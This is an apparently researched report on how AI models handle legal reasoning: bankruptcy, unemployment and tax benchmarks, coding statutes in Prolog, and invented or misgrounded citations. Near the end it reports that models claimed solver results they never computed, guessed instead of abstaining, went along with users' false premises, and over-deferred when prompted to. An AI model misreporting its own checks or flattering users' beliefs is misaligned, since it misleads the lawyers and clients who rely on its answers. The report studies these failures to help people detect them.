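Scores for address histories fall most sharply between three and four addresses, then nearly level off. At five addresses, all six reasoning models (those that write out long intermediate reasoning) scored between 0.67 and 0.71. Such different models would be unlikely to score so similarly if their errors were unrelated. They may all misread the 730-day rule in the same way, or the answer key may treat some histories in an unexpected way.

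More possessions make the problem harder because they have to share the same limited exemptions, as the car and the savings did above. The strongest models handled this well, but distracting statements hurt performance much more. In one case, a debtor's name is on a savings account that holds a gift to a 14-year-old nephew, and the debtor spends four weeks in another state on a boating course. Neither fact matters, since the money isn't the debtor's and the trip doesn't change where the debtor lives.

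Irrelevant facts of this kind cut o3's score for finding the best plan from 0.88 to 0.15, while its score for calculating how much property stays unprotected fell only from 0.87 to 0.76. The drop may be larger for plans because a plan has to be right for every item. A model that includes the nephew's account and covers it with the general-purpose exemption may still get the right total, but its plan exempts property the debtor doesn't own.

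Lou and Shin found that three frontier models did worse on multiple-choice legal questions when the researchers placed blocks of 10 or 30 sentences of scenic description before and after the questions. The ranking of the models also changed, so the best model on tidy questions may not be the best one for a client's rambling email. Lou and Shin suspect that immaterial facts that sound relevant, which real people include all the time, would hurt performance more than scenery does.

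Servantez and colleagues also gave the models the correct answers to earlier steps. When they told GPT-5 which lists of exemptions were available, its score for matching possessions to exemptions rose from 0.71 to 0.98, so most of its errors on that task came from choosing the wrong state's law at the start. Its score for the total unprotected property rose from 0.65 to 0.92 when it knew the available lists but, surprisingly, fell to 0.59 when it received the matching exemptions for each possession. The researchers suspect that training on whole problems makes reasoning models worse at continuing from someone else's half-finished solution. If they are right, pasting a colleague's partial analysis into a prompt may help less than expected.

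Real bankruptcy cases are harder in some ways than the test cases. The researchers left out exemptions that depend on vague standards such as "reasonably necessary", and they removed references to outside laws or copied in the relevant text. They also accepted dollar amounts within 5% of the right figure. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models would probably score higher, but only rerunning the test would show whether the drops have disappeared.

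### Facts that nobody has mentioned

A missing fact is harder to notice than an irrelevant one, because nothing in the prompt draws attention to it. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning When Not to Decide* with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which gave them access to its training materials for the staff who decide unemployment claims. They wrote 250 questions and withheld between one and four critical facts from 56% of them, so that the right response to those was "inconclusive" and a list of what to find out.

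In one example, a worker quits after the employer cuts the hourly rate from $35 to $25 for budget reasons. Colorado's rules require the cut to have been unreasonable and the worker to have objected to it. Staff also have to consider whether the cut affected everyone in the same job. The account leaves out whether the worker objected and whether others in the same job had their pay cut, yet it reads as complete.

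The researchers gave the statutes and official guidance to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for questions about uploaded documents. The four systems got 84% to 90% of the complete cases right but only 15%, on average, of the incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the claimant as ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Cases with a single missing fact were generally the hardest, presumably because they look most like complete ones. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM identified only 7% of those as incomplete.

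The 15% is partly due to how the researchers wrote the prompt. They requested a "clear determination" in one paragraph and did not mention that the models could defer. When the researchers told the models to answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing, accuracy on the incomplete cases rose from 30% to 90% for GPT-5.2 and from 8% to 44% for Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-5.2 also began to defer on cases it could have decided, and its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. An agency that used this prompt would avoid many baseless denials, but it would also send staff to look for facts they already had.

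### Tax returns

*TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, combines missing facts with long calculations. It has 55 invented taxpayers for the 2025 tax year and 3,142 coded rules that cover 63 issues in US federal income tax. Each rule fills in one field of a tax form and records the facts it requires, when it applies and its official source. Running the rules on a taxpayer's facts produces the correct return and shows where every number came from. A certified public accountant checked every rule and every return.

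The model receives some of the facts, a collection of guidance from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and an empty workbook. It can get the remaining facts only by asking a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the question asked. Each case has a 30-minute limit.

Of the nine models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of perfect returns, with every checked field right in 64.0% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct fields, 91.9%, and reached the right final outcome on the main form in 81.8% of cases. A return has many fields and one error makes it wrong, so a model that gets 91.9% of fields right can still make errors on many returns.

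The stronger models' errors cluster in a few issues, whereas weaker models made mistakes across all issues. Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average. This deduction is typical of rules that require a long chain of steps. A taxpayer can deduct only the costs above 7.5% of adjusted gross income, which depends on nearly all the income entries before it. Someone with $80,000 of income and $9,000 of costs can deduct $3,000. If the model leaves out $10,000 of income, it will calculate a deduction of $3,750, even if it applies the medical rule correctly. Costs that insurance has repaid don't count either, and a taxpayer may not mention the repayment unless asked.

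*RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, contains 816 problems on airline baggage fees, basketball transfers and income tax, with the rules supplied in the prompt. Models from 2024 often confused similar rules, and they made arithmetic errors even when they used the right rule. On the easiest baggage problems, OpenAI's o1-preview correctly applied 97% of the rules it used, but it used only 89% of the rules it needed and got the final fee right in 54% of cases.

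In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) gave models every fact needed for 51 fairly simple federal returns. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of the returns exactly right in July 2025. Some errors were tiny. For a single parent with $26,000 of taxable income, Claude Opus 4 applied the tax brackets, a sensible method, and arrived at $2,789. But the IRS instructions for that line require people with less than $100,000 of taxable income to look up the tax in a table, which gives $2,792.

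### Why the scores do not form one trend

The 32% score from July 2025 and the 64% score from 2026 come from tests that measured different things, so they don't show that models have become twice as good at tax. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with results from current models on TaxCalcBench returns for the 2025 tax year. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, which has 193 private questions, is scored in yet another way.

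| Test | What the model had | What counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bock and colleagues | All facts, no tools | Returns with every checked line exact | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 32% |
| Han and colleagues | All facts and tax instructions | Returns with every checked line exact | Claude Opus 5.5: 40%; GPT-6: 38% |
| Han and colleagues | The same, plus web search | Returns with every checked line exact | Claude Opus 5.5: 64%; GPT-6: 66% |
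| DAPLab | Some facts only on request, IRS guidance, a workbook | Returns with every checked field right | Claude Opus 5.5: 64.0% |
| Vals AI | An agent with a time limit | Average score across questions, with another model as judge | Claude Fable 5.1: 77.64% |

On the same kind of return, Opus 5.5 scores 40% without web search and 64% with it. That gap is three times as large as the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and Opus 5.5 without search in 2026. The first two rows are the closest to a like-for-like comparison, though their tax years differ. This comparison suggests that unaided calculation has improved only a little, and most of the visible gain seems to come from letting models look things up and use tools.

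### What helps

General instructions to reason more carefully do little to improve accuracy, because models like GPT-5.2 already reason at length without being told to. Afane and colleagues tried five well-known techniques on GPT-5.2, such as working step by step, exploring several lines of reasoning and having copies of the model debate one another. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 71%, compared with 80% when the model was simply told to defer if facts were missing.

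Steps taken from the law work better. Afane and colleagues had one model call extract a checklist of requirements from the official guidance. A second call compared the checklist with the facts and marked each requirement as satisfied, with a quotation, or as unaddressed. A third reviewed those marks and decided whether enough was known to proceed. With Sonnet 4.5 making all three calls, the method was right on 89% of both the complete and the incomplete cases. Overall accuracy fell to 78% when one call did all three jobs. The separate reviewer helped most in spotting gaps.

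The 89% comes from cases that the researchers made incomplete by deleting facts. Real files contain vague statements and contradictory accounts, which are harder to check against a list of requirements. Still, a person can use the method without special software by asking the model first for the list of requirements, then for the fact that meets each one, and then for a conclusion.

A model can also notice that a fact is missing but ask a poor question about it. *LexPilot* (2026) tests models on Chinese civil-law consultations with laypeople. One specialised legal model did relatively well at detecting omissions but was worse than most general models at asking useful questions about them. It may therefore help to have a person read the model's questions before they go to a client. TaxLab's simulated taxpayer is easier to question than a real client, since it always understands the question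 and knows the answer.

Official guidance helps, but the size of the gain varies. Access to IRS documents raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of perfect returns in TaxLab by 7.3 percentage points. In the tests by Han and colleagues, web search added 28 points for GPT-6 but only 8 for Fable 5.1. A worked example can also help. When Zhou and colleagues gave o1-preview one easy problem with its solution, the model's accuracy on the hardest baggage problems rose from 21% to 46%.

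Settling the threshold questions first, by hand if necessary, also helps. In the bankruptcy cases, telling GPT-5 which lists of exemptions were available removed most of its errors in matching possessions to exemptions. A lawyer can work out which lists are available in a few minutes from a list of addresses and dates.

Arithmetic is the easiest part to hand over to other software. Zhou and colleagues saw a large improvement when outside tools did the mathematics and logic. Han and colleagues got every test return right by having GPT-6 write the tax forms as a program before any taxpayer's numbers were entered.

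## Turning the rule into code

GPT-6 got every return right in that last test because it wrote a program to do the calculations instead of doing them itself. People have coded statutes by hand since at least 1986, when researchers published the British Nationality Act as a program in Prolog, a programming language for logic. Translating a statute into code takes much less work with a language model.

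A person or a language model has to translate both the rule and the facts of the case into code. A solver, a conventional program that works out what follows from the rules and facts it receives, then computes the answer. The solver always gives the same answer for the same input, so nearly all errors come from the translations. How well the method works depends mostly on whether a model or a person translates the rule.

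### One tax rule in three forms

Section 1(a) of the US Internal Revenue Code sets tax rates for married couples who file a joint return. For taxable income over $36,900 but not over $89,150, the tax is $5,535 plus 28% of the excess over $36,900. (These are old amounts, and a current return uses others.)

In plain logic, the rule is an "if" statement with three conditions. If a person files a joint return for a year, and their taxable income is more than 36,900, and it is at most 89,150, then their tax is 5,535 plus 28% of the income above 36,900.

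In Prolog, with two facts about an invented taxpayer and a question at the end, this becomes:

```
joint_return(alice, 2017).
taxable_income(alice, 2017, 50000).

tax(P, Year, Tax) :-
    joint_return(P, Year),
    taxable_income(P, Year, Income),
    Income > 36900,
    Income =< 89150,
    Tax is 5535 + 0.28 * (Income - 36900).

?- tax(alice, 2017, Tax).
```

The first two lines state the facts that Alice filed a joint return for 2017 and that her taxable income was 50,000. The underscore joins two words into one name, and the brackets hold the things the name relates. A word that starts with a lowercase letter, such as `alice`, stands for one particular thing. A word that starts with a capital, such as `Income`, is a blank that Prolog fills in with the same value throughout the rule. The sign `:-` means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and a full stop ends a statement. `=<`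 means "at most", `*` means "times", and `is` makes Prolog calculate the expression on its right. `?-` marks a question.

Prolog finds Alice's income, checks it against both limits and returns 9,203, which is 5,535 plus 28% of 13,100. If a model left out the step that subtracts 36,900, the program would still run without an error and return 19,535.

Missing facts cause errors that are harder to notice. If the program recorded a joint return for Alice only for 2016, Prolog would return "false". This means that it could not prove any amount, but a careless reader might think Alice owes nothing. Longer programs often use a default when a fact is missing. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) includes a tax program that treats people as single unless it can establish that they are married, a surviving spouse or a head of household. If a model using that program left out a marriage,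 the program would produce a plausible tax bill for the wrong filing status.

### When the model writes the whole program

DeonticBench has 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The models either answered directly, wrote a Prolog program from the legal text alone, or wrote one after seeing worked examples. The table shows results for two of the eight main models on the hard questions. The first two columns give the percentage of amounts the models got right to within a dollar. The other columns give macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two possible answers, so always giving the same answer scores badly.

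| Model and method | Tax owed | Baggage fees | Tax, yes/no | Immigration appeals | Housing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct answer | 33.5 | 37.8 | 59.5 | 52.6 | 20.8 |
| o3, program | 44.4 | 18.5 | 32.3 | 48.5 | 39.6 |
| o3, program with worked examples | 15.2 | 90.8 | 29.5 | 49.4 | 43.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct answer | 41.2 | 6.2 | 70.0 | 7.2 | 32.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, program | 21.9 | 5.7 | 43.9 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
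| Claude Sonnet 4.5, program with worked examples | 21.6 | 85.8 | 28.7 | 63.1 | 42.9 |

No method was best on every task. Worked examples made o3 excellent at baggage fees but much worse at tax. One likely reason is that baggage programs resemble one another. In one case, a business-class passenger checks four heavy bags, two of them free, and the program tries every choice of the two free bags to find the lowest fee. A model given that search as an example can reuse it in other baggage cases. Tax cases draw on different sections each time, so an example may lead the model towards the wrong ones.

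o3's program scored 44.4% on the hard tax calculations, the best of the main models, though a coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, reached 45.8% in a supplementary run. There are only 35 of these questions, so each score could be off by about 15 points either way, and o3's result is practically indistinguishable from the 41.2% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored by answering directly.

The way the researchers chose the hard questions also affects the comparison. They had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each try twice to write a program for every question, kept the questions where at least one attempt failed, and then had people remove the ambiguous ones. This selection builds low scores into the test and biases the comparison against programs. An earlier step biased it the other way, because the researchers had already discarded every question for which o3 could not write a working program with the right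 answer in two attempts. All the models date from 2025.

The kind of mistake depended on the subject. In housing law, over 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common error was a wrong fact, such as the filing status. Baggage errors were mostly numerical. The solver's arithmetic is exact, but the models had written the wrong formulas or thresholds.

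Newer tests show higher scores with a looser use of code. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, gave models the statute as a file they could search with ordinary computer commands, and let them calculate in Python without having to code the law. On the hard tax calculations, GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% and Qwen3.5-397B, a large model with downloadable weights, from 53% to 77%. The much smaller Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%. Part of that fall may have been due to the ten-minute limit on each task, since the downloadable models ran out of time in about a quarter of their trials with this set-up.

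The two studies also report different baselines for GPT-5.1, which answered 28% of the hard baggage questions correctly without tools in the first study and 86% in the second. Prompts and settings evidently affect accuracy as much as the method does, so a small gap between methods in either study is weak evidence that one is better.

### Hand-checked rules and the option to refuse

The tax questions in DeonticBench come from SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment, a dataset from 2020. It contains nine sections of the federal tax code, edited to be self-contained and unambiguous, 376 cases written for the dataset, and Prolog translations of all the sections and cases, done by hand. In 100 of the cases, the question is how much tax someone owes.

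*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) used those 100 cases to compare several ways of dividing the work. In one, the model answered directly. In another, it wrote a program for both the rules and the facts. In a third, it translated only the facts, and the solver applied the hand-checked rules. For this third version, the model was also given the five most similar cases with their correct translations. The system gave no answer if the program crashed, printed no usable result or ran for more than ten seconds. Some versions also gave no answer unless two separate attempts produced the same result.

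| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Estimated cost per return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Direct answer | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model codes rules and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model codes facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| GPT-4.1 | Facts only, two attempts must agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40 |
| o3 | Direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3 | Model codes rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
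| o3 | Model codes facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |
| GPT-5 | Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5 | Model codes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 | Model codes facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| GPT-5 | Facts only, two attempts must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29 |

Every model in the table got its highest number of right answers with hand-checked rules. These rules nearly doubled GPT-4.1's score, bringing it level with GPT-5.

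Refusals reduced the number of wrong answers more than the error rate. When GPT-5 coded everything, its wrong answers fell from 24 to 13, but it answered only 66 cases. About 20% of those answers were wrong, compared with 24% when it answered directly. Broken code may crash, but code based on a misread rule usually runs normally. Requiring two attempts to agree catches some misreadings, but not those the model makes both times.

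The cost estimate is for a hypothetical company that files returns with the system and pays for its mistakes. If the system overstates the tax, the company pays the excess. If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 and more than 10%, the company pays a 20% penalty on the shortfall. Smaller shortfalls cost nothing. A refusal costs $270, the average American's cost of filing according to the Internal Revenue Service, so a system that always refused would cost $270 per return.

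GPT-5's best result was $15.78. The paper's text attributes this figure to the version in which two attempts must agree, but its table lists $29.28 for that version. The $13.50 difference equals the cost of five more refusals spread over 100 returns. The wrong answers that the second attempt removed had apparently cost nothing, presumably because they were small underpayments, though a real taxpayer would still owe the missing tax.

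The estimate also leaves out the labour of translating the statutes into code, and a single large error can account for most of it. GPT-4.1 with hand-checked rules got 87 cases right at an estimated $248, with a margin of error of $342. The figures are useful for comparing methods on simplified law, but are a poor guide to what a tax service should charge.

### Questions the models had seen in training

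SARA has been public for years, so a model may remember its questions. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models to pick the original wording of a SARA case from among close paraphrases. After correction for lucky guesses, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o about 25%.

The researchers then changed the numbers in the cases and the rules, and recalculated the answers. On yes/no questions that involve a calculation, Gemini 3 Pro's direct answers fell from 99% to 75% correct and GPT-5's from 98% to 73%. When the same models only translated the facts and a solver applied hand-coded rules, their scores stayed at 98% and 95%. On questions about the amount of tax, GPT-5.1's direct answers fell from 82% to 66%, and its score with the solver fell from 83% to 77%.

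Memory probably explains part of the drop. GPT-4.1, which did much worse on the quiz, did not lose accuracy on the altered yes/no questions. But some of the new false statements were only 1% to 5% away from the correct amount, which may have made them harder than the originals. The solver also had a large advantage because the researchers gave it the same hand-coded rules that produced the answer key. The experiment is good evidence that models translate facts consistently, but it can't show whether they would translate a new statute correctly.

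Direct answers were usually about ten points more accurate than programs on conceptual questions that needed no calculation, such as whether someone counts as a dependent.

### Coding a law once for many cases

A program that thousands of people will use is worth checking much more carefully than one written for a single case. Han and colleagues had models turn each calculated line of the tax forms into a small function. They ran these functions on practice returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and had the model rewrite any function whose output differed from the expected one. For the final test, they used returns prepared by accountants.

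GPT-6's first program got 95% of the final returns right, and the repaired program got all of them right. Claude Opus 5.5 started at 52.5% and reached 85% with this method, or 95% when it revised the program more freely after seeing its errors. GPT-5.5 went from 17.5% to 95%. For most models, good practice cases mattered more than the first draft. But tax forms are easier to code than statutes because the tax authority has already gathered the rules into numbered steps, and a perfect score on a few dozen returns does not show that the program is right for every taxpayer.

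The potential saving is considerable. The US government spent $16 million and more than two years building Direct File, its own tax-filing system.

Some governments write laws as programs, a practice known as rules as code. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand's Better Rules programme began in 2018, and Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since the same year. The French tax administration has coded parts of its law in Catala, a language designed for statutes. In 2020 the Australian state of New South Wales coded a regulation on community gaming, and its consumer agency built a compliance tool that uses the code.

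Language models are a newer addition, and there is less evidence on them. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of the output was syntactically valid. This figure measures only whether the code followed Catala's grammar, so a program with the wrong tax rate could still count as valid.

A South Korean university experiment comes closer to testing benefit rules. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, hand-coded the rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized, a status that brings advantages in tax, finance and public procurement. The program's results matched 89.1% of 10,901 annual statements in which listed firms disclosed their status.

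A transitional clause outside the main text of the law let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018, even if they exceeded the new limits. Adding this clause and a related limit on grace periods raised the program's agreement with the firms' statements for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%. One sentence in the clause can be read in two ways, and the firms' statements matched Bae's reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the readings differ.

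Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then wrote their own programs from different selections of the law. For three of them, Bae's method of selecting provisions seemed to help less when Bae compared their programs with the firms' statements than with the hand-written program. A test can therefore overstate a program's accuracy if the same reading of the law shaped both the provisions supplied and the answer key. The firms' statements are also an imperfect standard, and some of the remaining disagreements probably arose because Bae had no data on who owned the firms.

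### A wrong program that runs

The best argument for code is that other people can check it. If the code returns 19,535 instead of 9,203, a lawyer can trace the error to one line, and fixing that line removes the error from every later case. When a model answers directly, its written reasoning may not be what produced the result. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) adds that compliance staff can run tests on the code and revise individual parts.

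Someone who understands both the law and the code still has to do that checking. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models turn ten EU provisions into logical trees of conditions. A solver then listed the cases on which any two trees gave different results. Even trees with nearly the same structure gave different results on many cases. On Article 5 of the AI Act, the models split evenly over whether the ban covers a police system that uses biometric data to sort people by race. Legal commentators disagree about this too. Someone who saw only one tree would see no sign of the dispute.

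A similar problem arose with section 121 of the US tax code, which concerns gains from selling a home. In an experiment described in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), the first Prolog version encoded only one of two readings of the limit for couples, so it could not show that the two readings sometimes give different results.

The user also needs to confirm that the solver actually ran. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, had five models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic and then classify them by running a solver. All five sometimes reported a result without executing the logic, and the real solver gave a different one. The user should ask for the program and the solver's own output, because a model's statement that it checked the answer formally is not evidence that it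 did.

In the same study, the genuine solver often gave more cautious answers than the models. One agreement covered information "regardless of the way or form" of disclosure. Most readers would take that to include spoken information, but that follows logically only if someone adds the assumption that speaking is a form of disclosure. Programs need many such assumptions, and each is a small legal decision.

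Some terms, such as "reasonable", cannot be coded because they call for judgement. Lawyers call them open-textured. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) observes that tax law suits coding because it has relatively few of them. Bae's study includes a contrasting example from Germany, where insurers may challenge a hospital's right to perform certain operations if they have "justified substantial doubts" that it will do enough of them. Over four years, the share of hospitals below the required number that could still perform the operations rose from 34% to 64%. Insurers applied the standard differently from year to year, so no fixed formula would have reproduced their decisions.

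Coded rules must be kept up to date. In Bae's test on American returns, using the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of them. Every amount in the code needs a date, and someone has to watch for amendments and transitional clauses. This work is worthwhile for a tax authority that applies the same rules to millions of people, but much harder to justify for a firm with one question about one contract.

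A rule that mixes calculation with judgement can be coded in part. *Machina Pauliana* does this for the Dutch rules that let creditors undo certain transactions made before a bankruptcy. A person wrote the legal conditions in Catala, and a language model answers the open questions, with explanations based on case law. The program then combines those answers in the same way every time. The remaining uncertainty is in the individual answers, which a lawyer can see and correct.

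## How a confident misreading arises and how to detect one

Errors are harder for a lawyer to notice in finished prose than in a program that lists each open question. Looking up a citation reveals some errors, but finding others requires reading the source, comparing the answer with the case file, or asking the model again with something changed. The table sorts misreadings, several of which can occur in one answer, by the check that would expose them.

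| Error | Example | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | A court filing cites "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist | Look up the name, number and date together in an official source |
| Misgrounded citation | The answer cites Article 26 of the AI Act for the duty to run a quality management system, which is in Article 16 | Find the sentence in the source that supports the claim |
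| Omitted exception or qualifier | "A system that performs only a narrow procedural task is not high-risk", with no mention that systems that profile people never get this exemption | Read to the end of the article, then look for provisions that refer to it |
| Confused neighbouring concepts | The answer calls a punch that missed "battery", which requires contact, when it may be assault | Write out both definitions and test the facts against each |
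| Invented fact | "The worker accepted the pay cut", when the file contains nothing about the worker's reaction | Trace every fact in the answer to the file |
| Accepted false premise | A charity writes, "We give away the AI tool we built, so we aren't its provider", and the answer lists only a deployer's duties | Ask again without the premise |
| Right verdict, wrong reason | The gas contractor needs no impact assessment "because it is a private company" | Change the case so that the two reasons lead to different verdicts |

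*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (Hu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lists similar errors for statutes. A simple lookup catches wrong law names, wrong section numbers and invented provisions, but not irrelevant provisions or advice that contradicts the law.

### Citations that do not exist

The best-known error rates are out of date. Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked models about American federal court cases, and the share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to Lou and Shin. Magesh and colleagues then tested commercial legal research tools, some of them advertised by their vendors as free of hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to Demir (2026) in *Commit or Abstain?*.

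Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had a law graduate check every reference to a law or precedent in 189 answers. The graduate found that 14.8% of the 2,575 references to laws and 66.9% of the 441 references to precedents were wrong. Models probably do better on statutes because many texts repeat a code's limited number of articles, whereas few texts discuss any one judgment. Supplying the relevant statutes cut Claude 3 Opus's overall error rate from 17.6% to 5.1%, but o3's only from 30.8% to 22.8%.

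These models are old now, and o3 alone produced 539 of the 676 errors. The graduate also checked only whether names, numbers and quotations matched the real source, so a genuine article cited for the wrong point counted as correct.

Newer models do not always invent fewer citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The share of false citations fell from about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, so readers are less likely to recognise a false one. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, though, and a product that searches a legal database before it answers should invent fewer cases than a model working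 from memory.

Anyone looking up a citation should check all its parts. Liu and colleagues describe a filing in which a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to a different case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*, so a search for the number alone would have found a real judgment.

A citation missing from a database may still be real, because databases have gaps. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same generated text against two versions of one national registry, built ten weeks apart. The apparent share of invented citations fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%.

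Software can help with this work, but it raises many false alarms. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and asked it to find false citations in excerpts from legal briefs. It found 84.4% of them, but its F1 score of 55.0% implies that roughly six in ten of its alarms were false. It caught only 52.8% of wrong page references.

### Real citations that do not support the claim

Demir reports that a public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and that in 933 of them someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. For example, one lawyer's filing cited the Pennsylvania case *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule that plaintiffs must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. Liu and colleagues note that the case exists but does not contain that rule.

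Giving a model the full source reduces this error but does not eliminate it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models complete opinions from New York's highest court, each with a one-line claim about its contents, and asked whether the opinion supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The models wrongly accepted 4.3% of contradicted claims and 15.4% of claims that the opinion did not address. Recognizing that a claim is not addressed requires checking the whole opinion, while a contradiction can be found in a single sentence.

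Llama 3.3 70B accepted 48.8% of the unaddressed claims, while Gemini 3 Flash accepted only 3.7%. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to collect the examples they based the claims on.

At least six of the seven models failed on a claim that described a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. The opinion mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the state's traffic law, and the models supplied the rest from memory. They were right about the statute, so the error was arguably harmless here, but the same habit is dangerous when the remembered law is out of date or comes from another state.

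A different problem arises when the right source is missing altogether. American judges often follow a citation with a short statement in brackets of what the cited case decided, called its holding. Demir used a test that blanks out the holding and asks a model to choose it from five options. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". The models still picked a holding in most of those questions:

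| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a right one was present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Several of these models are current, but they are small, inexpensive versions that Demir ran with little or no intermediate reasoning, so the strongest models probably do better. The pattern still matches what happens when a search misses the deciding provision and returns neighbouring ones. Demir cites Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that models learn to guess because training and testing give credit for a lucky guess and none for saying "I don't know".

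Requiring a second model to agree reduces the number of wrong picks. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a differently built model chose the same option, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions. But the share of questions a person would have to review even though the right holding was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

The best way to check a single answer is to ask the model for the exact sentence that supports each claim, search for that sentence in the official text, and read the passage around it. If the sentence supports the claim only when combined with general knowledge, the citation is misgrounded even if the claim is true.

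### Errors that the user brings in

A model often accepts the assumptions in a question. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tested models on questions containing 51 false assumptions about Islamic law. GPT-5 and Grok-4 accepted 18% to 25% of them, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86%. These models are older now, but the error is easy to provoke because most people who ask about the law already have a theory about it.

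In legal advice, the premise may be the client's entire account of events. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of simulated consultations, describes models that took the client's account and interests as their starting point and then assembled legal support for them. Every article cited in such an answer may be genuine and relevant, but the answer is wrong because the model never tested the client's account.

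Stating an opinion in the question also causes errors. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which tested general rather than legal questions, found that models made more mistakes when the user added a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France. In these cases, models trained to sound warmer had an error rate about 11 percentage points higher than the originals. A friendly legal assistant may therefore need more checking than a dry one.

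The remedy is to ask a neutral question. The charity in the table could ask, "Who counts as the provider of this tool, and why?" Someone in a dispute can also ask from the other side's point of view. If the model supports whoever is asking, neither answer is very reliable.

### Why fluent wording and a correct article number mislead

A person who cites "Article 27(1)" has usually opened the law, and a person who uses its vocabulary correctly has usually studied it. A language model can easily produce both the citation and the vocabulary, whether or not its conclusion follows from the law.

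A partial check can make a reader more confident in a misreading, because each detail that matches feels like confirmation. In the gas case, the number, subject and wording of Article 27(1) all seem to support the wrong answer, and only the exception shows that it is wrong. An omission is especially hard to notice because the answer contains no false sentence to check.

Neighbouring concepts are hard to separate for a similar reason. They share most of their vocabulary, and textbooks often cover them in the same chapter. *RFEval* (2026), which tests whether models' reasoning matches their answers, uses such confusions as flaws designed to be plausible. Its examples include mistaking hearsay for character evidence and reducing a multi-factor legal test to a single factor.

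Successive versions of a rule can be just as similar. Under China's earlier Succession Law, the descendants of a child who had died before the deceased could inherit in that child's place. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* explains that the Civil Code extended this right to the children of a sibling who had died first. A model working from the old law could describe inheritance by representation accurately and still wrongly tell a niece that she cannot inherit in her dead parent's place.

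People without legal training are the most exposed to confident misreadings because they are the least able to detect them. Lou and Shin also expect them to give extra weight to an AI's answer because it seems authoritative, particularly when it agrees with a theory they already hold.

### Does the verdict depend on the rule?

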